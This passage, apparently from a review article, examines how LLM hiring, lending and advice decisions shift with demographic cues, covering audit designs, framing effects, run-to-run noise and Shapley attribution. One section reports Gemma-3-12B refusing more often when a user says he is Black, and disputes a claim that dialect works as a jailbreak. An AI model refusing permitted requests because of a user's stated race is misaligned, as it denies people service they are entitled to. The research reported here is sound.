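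The most recent replication, *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026), found small effects. Havinga ran all 9,450 prompts on six "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options so that software can act on them. Five of the six favoured women significantly, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. Replacing a man with a woman changed the more likely answer in 1% to 3.5% of cases. One of the models, Jev, also changed its answer on 1.4% of prompts when Havinga sent them again unchanged, so some of its individual changes are noise. Age mattered more than gender in two models, whose log-odds fell by about 0.32 and 0.18 as the person's age rose from 20 to 100.

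Havinga notes that some of the dataset's published texts are cut off or still contain a template tag, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt the scenarios as tightly controlled templates. A more basic limitation is that each question has one fixed set of facts, so the original design can't show whether a score of +0.10 is equivalent to a week of experience or several years.

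### Putting qualifications in the same equation

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, varied the qualifications too. They built fictional candidates for 177 US occupations from public labour statistics, drawing education, experience, grades and skills independently. Each résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. A model read two résumés for the same job, from candidates with different qualifications, and picked one by answering "1" or "2". Each of the 29 models made 70,800 choices.

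The equation uses the differences between the two candidates:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (difference in demographics) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position)

Anything that the candidates have in common cancels, so there is no intercept. These are the results for the 20 models that had been trained to follow instructions:

| Difference between the candidates | Coefficient | Chance of being chosen in an otherwise even pair |
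|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.119 | 53% |
| Black rather than white | +0.079 | 52% |
| Disabled rather than not | −0.066 | 48% |
| One more year of education | +0.122 | 53% |
| One more year of work experience | +0.522 | 63% |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | +0.467 | 61% |
| General skills one standard deviation higher | +0.339 | 58% |
| Has the technology skills in demand | +0.479 | 62% |
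| Position in the prompt | −0.007 | 50% |

Suppose a man has six months more experience than a woman and they match in every other way except gender. His extra experience adds 0.261 to his log-odds of being chosen, and her gender subtracts 0.119. The result is 0.142, which corresponds to a 54% chance that the model chooses him.

Wang and colleagues correctly describe the advantage for women as comparable to a year of education, but these models give education little weight. Dividing the advantage by the coefficient for work experience instead gives just under three months of experience. By the same measure, being Black adds the equivalent of a little under two months, and being disabled subtracts about a month and a half. All three effects are therefore small compared with an ordinary difference in qualifications, though they could still decide many close contests if employers used these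 models widely.

All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, whereas the effect of disability was positive in some models and negative in others. The estimates don't depend much on assuming that effects add. A method based on decision trees, which allows for interactions, gave +0.138 for women and +0.078 for Black candidates. Another tree-based method gave smaller effects in the same direction, +0.076 and +0.033.

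The near-zero coefficient for position is easier to misread because it pools 20 models, and a preference for the first résumé in some could cancel a preference for the second in others. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found strong order effects in all four models they tested. Each chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% in Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Randomising the order keeps such an effect from distorting the gender coefficient, but the order can still affect the result for an individual applicant, whose résumé appears in only one position.

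### The weights in one model's scores

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) paired each of 10,800 freelance software developers with each of 16 project descriptions, based on a European online marketplace. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated all 172,800 matches on a 10-point scale. The developers' first names signalled a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man.

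Every effect is relative to a strong reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree and a perfect match to the project. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and the wrong technical skills lowered it by 0.7. A bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06. A female name raised it by 0.002 and an Arabic name by 0.001, but neither effect was statistically significant.

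This weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in the scores (an R-squared of 0.90). A random forest, which can also represent interactions and curved relationships, reached only 0.93. In this setting, the language model behaved almost as if it added up points for each attribute, though the fit does not show whether it computes scores that way internally. The R-squared also depends on the mix of candidates, a third of whom had far too little experience.

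Some of the weights might surprise an employer. Freelancers scored lower if they asked for either less or more than the client's daily rate. The model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, even though the profile stated the freelancer's experience separately.

### What post-training changes

The training that turns a base model into an assistant, called post-training or alignment, could change how much each detail about a person affects the model's decisions. Comparing the model before and after this training shows whether it does.

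Wang and colleagues made ten such comparisons. They report that alignment increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. But the base models chose almost at random, so all their coefficients were small. The weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%. The last column of the table below divides each coefficient after post-training by its value before.

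| Difference between the candidates | Base | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 |
| One year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills, one standard deviation | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grades, one standard deviation | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 |

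Most of the amplification therefore comes from the models responding more strongly to everything in the résumé. Measured in months of work experience, the advantage of women rose only from 3.3 to 3.8 and that of Black candidates from 2.4 to 2.9, while the disability penalty fell from 4.4 to 2.6. The better measure depends on the question. A disabled applicant does face worse odds from the post-trained model than from one that chooses nearly at random, but the figures don't show that post-training made the models give disability more weight relative to merit.

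In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten developers. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants. One applicant appeared in eight versions, with names that signalled race and gender and a graduation date that implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran each prompt 20 times, with each applicant first in half the runs. They then regressed the share of wins on demographics and on how well each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy.

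The study's main finding concerns age. Base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and post-training widened the gap by another 3.6 points, with increases in eight of the ten models. Post-training also raised the selection rate of Black applicants by 1.5 points and of women by 1.1, but a few models account for much of this. Two base models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, disfavoured Black applicants by about seven points, and post-training removed nearly all of that. Without these two, the average shift for race was close to zero.

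The age result may reflect a penalty for seemingly slow career progress rather than for age itself. The profiles listed a current job title and a graduation date but no employment history, so an older applicant with the same title as a younger one may seem to have advanced more slowly. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Qualifications also gained weight, as in the hiring choices Wang and colleagues studied. Measures of fit accounted for 9.3% of the variance in base models' choices and 16.5% in post-trained models' choices, while demographics accounted for 1.5% and 1.6%. Post-training improved selection but hurt weaker applicants, because the models now agreed on whom to reject. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded this way rose from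 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. Among post-trained models, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

The developer of one model, Olmo 3, has released versions from several stages of training. The age penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then stayed at 9 points or more through the later stages. The same fine-tuning produced the largest single improvement in matching applicants' skills to jobs, so a developer could not simply leave it out.

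Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Of the safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that advocated equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This imbalance and measurements of the model's internal activations both fit the pattern of effects, but no one has yet retrained the model on balanced data to test whether the imbalance causes the penalty.

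### When the same qualification earns a different return

A coefficient near zero for a group means only that the group's advantages and disadvantages balance on average. To test whether a model applies the same standards to every group, researchers add interaction terms, which let the estimated effect of a qualification differ by group.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that such differences explained the near-zero effect of Arabic names. An Arabic man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than a European man with the same profile. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic men. If both men lacked experience but otherwise matched the project, the Arabic man would score 0.045 points higher. The gap changes sign with the quality of the application, so its average depends on how many strong and weak candidates the researcher includes. On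 a platform that shortlists only well-matched freelancers, Arabic men would mostly be at a disadvantage.

These differences are very small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3. Wang and colleagues found larger interactions. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log-odds by 0.19 for a white man without a disability, but by 0.32 for a white woman without one. This difference of 0.13 is about as large as women's average advantage, so a woman whose skills are one standard deviation below average would have little or no advantage over a similar man.

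Missing information had a different effect. Some of the fictional candidates had no work experience, and so no general skills either, because the résumé described those only under past jobs. This sharply lowered every candidate's chances, and lowered them by a further 0.040 for women and 0.050 for disabled candidates. The corresponding estimate for Black candidates, −0.019, was within its margin of error.

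Economists have proposed statistical discrimination as an explanation for similar patterns among human employers. An employer who can't observe a skill directly uses group membership as evidence about it. Wang and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation but leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. A regression can show that the same skill counts for more in one group, but not what the model inferred about that group.

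The separate effects of race, gender and education can add up to a result that looks like an interaction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat from 0 to 100. The prompts covered every combination of five attributes and held finances or work history constant. Of the eight combinations of gender, race and education, white men without degrees had the lowest average rating in all three settings: 75.9 for the loan, 92.7 for the interview and 86.6 for the flat.

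White men without degrees rank last because the models rated women, Black applicants and degree holders higher in each setting. Adding up only those three separate effects predicts averages of 75.8, 92.9 and 86.7 for this group, all within 0.2 points of the actual figures, so there is no sign of a further penalty for the combination. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions among gender, race and disability.

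### Scores and shortlists give different weights

How much weight a model gives a qualification also depends on the format of its answer. For 14 jobs in India, Roy and colleagues wrote résumés that met every stated requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, producing 210 résumés with a known order of quality. They tested four open models on these résumés in six answer formats, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a score from 0 to 100, and comparisons of two or four candidates.

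The scores sometimes changed when the shortlist decisions did not. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones to the basic résumé raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted every version every time. The required qualifications had detectably different weights in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model in regressions on the scores, but in only 15 in regressions on the shortlist decisions.

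An auditor who looked only at MiniMax-M3's shortlist for this job would conclude that the three required qualifications had no influence. A demographic cue could likewise lower every score without moving anyone across the threshold, and then affect the outcome as soon as the employer ranked applicants by score. Scores are hard to compare across models, however, because the cutoff that best reproduced a model's own shortlist ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 is above the cutoff for some models and below it for others. Scores can also be so close to the maximum that they have little room to rise. In Chupilkin's hiring scenario, the average rating was 94.7 and one rating in seven was exactly 100.

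Roy and colleagues also added surnames to the résumés, some associated with castes and tribes that India's constitution protects. They found no significant average effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual pairs could still differ greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Such a gap matters to the applicant with the lower score even if there is no average effect, but selected examples like these can't show whether the surname or some other instability caused it.

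Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash relied more on both skills and sociodemographic characteristics when it ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time. An audit of one format therefore doesn't cover another, even for the same model and the same candidates.

### Why studies disagree about direction

Most of these experiments found that models favour women, but Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. For all ten pairings of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

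| Study | How the prompt signals identity | What the model decides | Gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated labels | Which of two candidates to hire | Women +0.119 log-odds |
| Bone and colleagues | Names | Which of two applicants to interview | Women +3.1 points after post-training |
| Chupilkin | Stated labels | Rating for a job interview, 0–100 | Women +0.37 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Names | Rating of a freelancer, 10-point scale | None detected |
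| Havinga | Stated labels | Yes or no in 70 decisions | Women +0.02 to +0.10 log-odds |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men +0.98% to +2.82% |

The cues are one important difference. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues gave male versions words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and female versions words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". An employer could reasonably treat some of these words as relevant to pay, since a technical lead may earn more than a people manager. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions and the identity details separately. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the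 expert role. Where this identity effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap, so the descriptions explain much of the male advantage but not all of it.

The studies also asked the models different questions. A hiring choice reflects whom the model would favour, whereas a salary estimate can be a prediction of what employers pay. A model that has learned that men earn more could give them higher estimates and still prefer to hire women. No experiment here tests this directly, but there is a hint of it in the results for GPT-3.5, which gave men the higher salary estimates in this study and favoured women in the yes/no decisions of *Discrimination by LLMs*. The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because the same model family produced both results.

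For race, how identity is signalled may matter more. Stated labels produced advantages for Black applicants in studies by Chupilkin and by Wang and colleagues, while names produced effects near zero in most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with names in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave Black men lower scores. These studies also differ in their models, occupations, answer formats and amount of realistic hiring context, so isolating the effect of the cue requires changing it within one experiment.

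Differences in study design also complicate comparisons with human employers. According to Wang and colleagues, correspondence studies found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others. The corresponding averages for the models were 9% more for Black applicants and 6% fewer for disabled applicants. But human employers in such studies typically infer race from a name and can reject every applicant, whereas the models read an explicit label and had to choose one of two. Some of the difference in direction for race could come from the design.

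## Do different cues for the same trait or framing give the same answer?

Names and stated labels gave different results for race in the hiring experiments, but those experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the cue was responsible. A first name, a dialect, a statement such as "I am a Black man", or earlier messages in the conversation might each signal that a user is Black, but each also changes something else. A name can suggest a social class, a dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, and a conversation history adds a lot of text on another topic. An effect that a researcher attributes to race may come from one of these other differences.

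*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how models interpret the names in its hiring, lending and medical triage tests. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred was closely tied to race. Any effect of those names therefore reflects race, class and familiarity together.

### Four ways to signal the same race

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares these four cues in 14.8 million prompts. The researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 whether a user with certain symptoms should see a doctor, what salary the user should ask for, and whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. The names came from three lists and the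 conversation histories from two datasets. For dialect, a model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English and a native speaker reviewed the translations.

For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They correlated these shifts across questions for each pair of cues. Interchangeable cues would shift the answers to the same questions in the same way, giving a correlation near 1. Names from different lists correlated at about 0.99, and names and explicit labels at about 0.84. Conversation histories correlated with the other types of cue at about 0.7, and dialect correlated with them at only 0.49.

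The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while shifts for the same group correlated at 0.66 across different types of cue. So the pattern of answers depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Because a correlation does not capture a constant gap between groups, Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, though the majority is not necessarily right.

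Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, seem to contradict this with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between six cues tested on seven models, but they correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts from an uncued answer. Questions differ a lot in their usual answer whatever the cue, and that alone raises the correlation. The differences they found between groups depended far more on the cue. Out of 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute, they found significant group differences in 20 when the user stated the attribute, in 9 with a real conversation history, and in only 1 with a name in the system prompt. They suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request to tailor its answer. If so, audits that rely on such statements overestimate the differences that most users would encounter.

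### The race the model infers

Different cues may also give different answers because models often fail to connect a cue with a group. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The last two columns show how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Example | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
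|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages from a Black user | under 2% | under 2% |

These rates for names are far below the near-perfect recognition that Morla and colleagues found with full names, so a researcher can't assume a name that signals race in one experiment will do so in another.

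Tonneau and colleagues then predicted each model's answers from the cued race, the inferred race and the reading level of the prompt, comparing only versions of the same question. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in those it had a consistently larger effect than cued race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the estimated difference was $1,239 for inferred race and $238 for cued race.

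This fits the idea that a name matters mainly when the model takes it as a sign of race, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The researchers controlled which race they cued, but not which race the model inferred. If the names that a model recognises as Black are also the strongest signals of class, the effect attributed to inferred race would include any effect of class. The models also inferred race when asked a separate question, and may not have done so while giving advice.

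A cue can also affect the answer when the model doesn't infer the trait from it. OLMo2-7B never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. Wording is a likely explanation. Tonneau and colleagues measured each prompt's Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how much schooling a reader needs. The type of cue explained 45% of the variance in the prompts' grades, with conversation histories raising the grade and dialect lowering it. The grade also predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations, though not always in the same direction. When the grade was higher, Llama was less likely to recommend a doctor and OLMo2 was more likely to.

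For dialect, the comparison for a White user was standard English with no cue, so the "race gap" is a gap between two ways of writing. It still matters to people who write in the dialect, but to remove it, a developer would have to change how the model handles dialect rather than race.

### Labels compared with names and dialect

*Discrimination by LLMs* compared labels with names in the yes/no scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues. One version of each prompt stated the person's background and gender, and the other used one of four typical names instead. The table shows some of the effects on the log-odds of "yes", relative to a European-American or a man.

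| Group and cue | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Dutch | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, label | +0.157 | +0.380 | +0.327 | +0.407 |
| African-American, name | +0.055 | +0.059 | +0.157 | +0.051 |
| Woman, label | +0.194 | +0.274 | +0.107 | +0.094 |
| Woman, name | +0.043 | +0.140 | +0.007 | +0.016 |
| Moroccan, label | −0.087 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.218 |
| Moroccan, name | −0.082 | −0.127 | +0.206 | +0.043 |

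For African-Americans and women, names had a smaller effect than labels in both models and both languages. Across subject areas such as finance and education, the gaps between groups were on average 37% larger with labels than with names. For Moroccans, the stronger cue in GPT-4o depended on the language. In English, the model favoured people with Moroccan names but hardly responded to the label "Moroccan", while in Dutch the label had the larger effect. The favoured groups were broadly the same in the two languages, so the choice of cue could change the result more than translation did.

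The cue can also affect whether a model answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. In some prompts the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he made the request in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English, without an introduction. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user described himself as Black than as White. Those two prompts differ by one word, so the comparison is well controlled.

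For African American Vernacular English, Haq and Saldías's counts don't support their other claim, that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that bypasses safety filters. Of the 1,743 responses they classified as refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of these evasions to the self-described Black user, 116 to the user writing in African American Vernacular English, and 95 to the user writing in standard English with no introduction. Leaving out the introduction is therefore enough to explain the drop from 630 to 116. Only Singlish, with 16, drew fewer evasions than standard English with no introduction.

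### Swapping the source or the wording

The same methods apply to cues about the evidence, such as who supplied it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, use intervention-consistency testing, which changes a detail that should be irrelevant and checks whether the decision changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes. Their benchmark, ICE-Guard, contains 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and sentencing. A demographic swap changes a name, an authority swap changes the prestige of a source, and a framing swap rewords a fact, such as changing "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

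Across 11 models, the average flip rate was 5.8% for authority, 5.0% for framing and 2.2% for demographics. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers focus too narrowly on demographic bias. But about 5% of decisions also flipped in 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The averages for authority and framing are barely above that level, and the demographic average is below it.

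Finance accounts for the excess. Its flip rates were 22.6% for authority and 20.4% for framing, compared with averages of 3.9% and 3.3% over the other nine fields. Each model judged only ten cases per field and type of swap in this part of the study, so each finance rate comes from about 110 comparisons. Even so, the 95% interval for authority in finance runs from 15.7% to 31.5%, well above the control rate. There is good evidence that these models changed investment recommendations after such swaps, but little evidence that authority generally matters more than identity.

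### Framing disparity

Framing can also change the result of a bias test. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) defines framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. It turns Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios into flip pairs, each with a positive question about approving a request and a negative one about rejecting it.

Under the positive wording, all eight open models in the main test favoured women over men, by 0.05 to 0.14 in log-odds. Under the negative wording, the scores ranged from −0.69 to +0.09. The advantage for women that earlier studies found in these scenarios may therefore depend partly on asking about approval.

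The scores for non-binary people, relative to men, show two different patterns:

| Model | Positive wording | Negative wording | Framing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.244 | +0.299 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.215 | −0.247 | +0.462 |

Gemma was readier to say "yes" about a non-binary person than about a man under both wordings, whether "yes" helped or harmed that person. This is a simpler description of the results than Lim and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma favours non-binary people under one wording and men under the other. "No" is favourable under the negative wording, so the score of −0.247 means that the "non-binary" label raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.247. The average of the two scores, −0.016, estimates the label's effect on how favourably Gemma treats the person, and half the disparity between them, 0.231, estimates its effect on Gemma's readiness to say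 "yes". A general preference for "yes" can't explain this, because it would affect men equally and cancel out.

Lim and colleagues also found that prompts designed to reduce bias often lowered the average bias score without closing the gap between the two wordings. A developer who tracked only the average could miss bias that still appears when a user phrases the question differently.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

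A flipped answer shows that the model relied on the cue only if nothing else explains the flip. Random variation might explain it, because a model that samples its answers can give different answers to an identical prompt. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated 16 fictional medical cases six to ten times on each of six models in *Instability Floors*. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of identical runs disagreed, depending on the model. In the model they studied most closely, the rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. A single noise rate for every model and decision, like the 5% in ICE-Guard, can therefore be too high for some comparisons and too low for others.

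Even with the right noise figure, subtracting it from the flip rate doesn't give the size of the cue's effect. If a model approves an application with probability p without the cue and q with it, then two single answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average noise + (q − p)²

The average noise is the mean of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), the rates at which two runs of the same prompt give different answers. Suppose a cue lowers the chance of approval from p = 0.6 to q = 0.5. The group loses ten approvals per hundred applicants, but the flip rate is 0.50, only one percentage point above the average noise of 0.49. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness.

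The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, the applicant would be approved only without the cue in 30 of 100 pairs, and only with it in 20. McNemar's test compares these two counts and needs just one answer per prompt if there are enough cases, but it can miss a cue that helps some applicants and harms others. Setting the temperature to 0 also reduces the noise, but does not always eliminate it. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it removed all disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, while the answers of a model on a commercial service still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons.

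The noise measure also has to match the effect measure. Morla and colleagues show that even when the groups have no effect, the range of scores across six groups is on average 2.25 times the difference between two identical runs. They had made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used both labels and names, with more than one name per group, and compared each patient with a White man using the same case and random seed. In the larger of its two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Average pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on treatment was weaker because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage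 points in opioid decisions.

Some effects are clearly larger than the noise between runs. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), attempts to influence models' choices in triage dilemmas shifted the results by 15.0 percentage points on average, while two runs of the same baseline differed by 1.1 points.

### Changes to the text and changes to the facts

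A repeatable flip may still have little to do with the cue's meaning, because any edit to the prompt might have caused it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' design controls for this with one version of the prompt that contains a sham attribute and another that contains a rare word. Basu and Chakraborty propose replacing random words of the same length 20 times per case and counting a "win" when the real swap flips the decision more often than the random ones do. They treat a win rate above 55% as confirmation. But by their definition, a case can be a win only if its decision flipped, so the win rate can never exceed the flip rate. With flip rates around 5%, no cue could pass. Comparing the flip rate for real swaps with the rate for random ones would avoid this problem.

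Researchers can do the same for identity cues by separately varying the attributes that accompany them, for example by crossing names that signal race with details that signal class. Using several names per group also helps separate the group's effect from a quirk of one name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking what each cue leads the model to infer and what wording it adds, and reporting results for each cue instead of a single pooled figure. Framing tests need the same caution because one pair of wordings may not be typical. The next section includes a price cue that researchers tested across 1,024 wordings.

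Rewording a statement can also change the facts it asserts. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but a person could consistently accept one and reject the other. "95% survived" and "5% died" are a safer pair because they are arithmetically equivalent. For pairs that can't be checked with arithmetic, researchers can ask people whether one version could be true and the other false, and drop the pairs where that is possible.

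Finally, the cue may carry information that the model is right to use. In one finance case in ICE-Guard, a company has the same revenue and growth in both versions, but the "strong buy" rating comes either from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or from a retail investor's blog. A careful investor might also give the analyst's opinion more weight. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women, so medical advice that differs by gender is not always biased.

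Repetition cannot resolve this, because the model may be responding to the cue both reliably and reasonably. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance the combinations of attribute and decision for which a difference could be clinically defensible, and exclude them from claims of bias. In the investment case, a researcher could state the same track record for the analyst and the blog. If the model's recommendation still changed with the source, differences in past accuracy could no longer justify the change.

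## How can one decision be divided among the parts of its prompt?

Swapping one cue shows whether that cue can change a decision, but most decisions depend on many parts of the prompt. A bank that has to explain why a model refused a particular loan needs to know how much the income, a missed payment, the surname and the wording of the question each contributed. Testing them one at a time isn't enough, because the separate effects of interacting parts don't add up to the decision. The usual solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what several players have earned together.

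### The Shapley value

To apply Shapley's rule to a prompt, a researcher chooses the players, which are the units that receive credit, such as words, sentences or the fields of a form. A coalition is the set of players present in a given version of the prompt, and the reference is the version with no players present. The value function v gives each coalition a number, usually the log-odds of the decision for that version minus the log-odds for the reference. The empty coalition therefore has a value of zero, and the value of the coalition of all players is the total to be divided among them.

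A player's Shapley value is the average change in v when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players can join. With n players,

Shapley value of i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a coalition of |S| players. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the players in S come before i.

Suppose a loan application contains a high income (a) and an employer's letter confirming it (b). The income alone raises the log-odds of approval by 1, the letter alone has no effect, and the two together raise them by 3. If v is the increase in log-odds, then v(a) = 1, v(b) = 0 and v(ab) = 3.

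| Order | Change when the income joins | Change when the letter joins |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 | 2 |
| Letter first | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values, 2 for the income and 1 for the letter, add up to 3. The alone effects, measured by adding one player to the reference, are 1 and 0. The removal effects, measured by taking one player out of the full prompt, are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. All three measures would agree if the income and the letter didn't interact. An applicant deciding whether to leave out the letter should look at its removal effect of 2, not its Shapley value of 1.

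Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same credit.
- **Null player:** a player that never changes the value gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if two value functions are added together, so are the credits.

These axioms make the division consistent, but they don't guarantee that a credit predicts how changing the prompt would affect the decision. A later section covers impossibility results on that point. Lewontin's objection still applies, because the axioms don't follow from the data.

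Mohammadi gives two hypothetical cases in which a single number would mislead. In the first, each of two edits raises the log-odds by 2 when made alone but lowers the log-odds by 2 when the other is already there. Both then have a Shapley value of zero, the same as an edit that never has any effect. In the second, either of two words raises the log-odds by 2 and having both adds nothing more, as when an application states the income twice. Each removal effect is then zero, as if neither word mattered, while each Shapley value is 1. He therefore reports the alone and removal effects beside every Shapley value.

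### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who analysed weighted voting in 1965, averages the same changes but gives every coalition equal weight:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all S without i of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

With two players, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, but with three they can differ. Suppose three players produce 6 together and nothing otherwise, so a player adds value only by joining when both others are present. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the players can join. Each player comes last in a third of them, so each Shapley value is 6/3 = 2, and they add up to 6. The Banzhaf value averages over the four coalitions a player can join. Only one contains both others, so each Banzhaf value is 6/4 = 1.5, and they add up to 4.5.

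The Banzhaf value is a simple average effect over random versions of the prompt, which makes it easy to interpret if a researcher doesn't need shares of a total. The Shapley value is suited to dividing one decision into such shares.

Both formulas assume that any set of parts can appear together in a prompt. But some parts exclude each other, such as two alternative instructions about tone. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) handles this by averaging a part's effect only over the prompts that could contain it.

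### What stands in for an absent word

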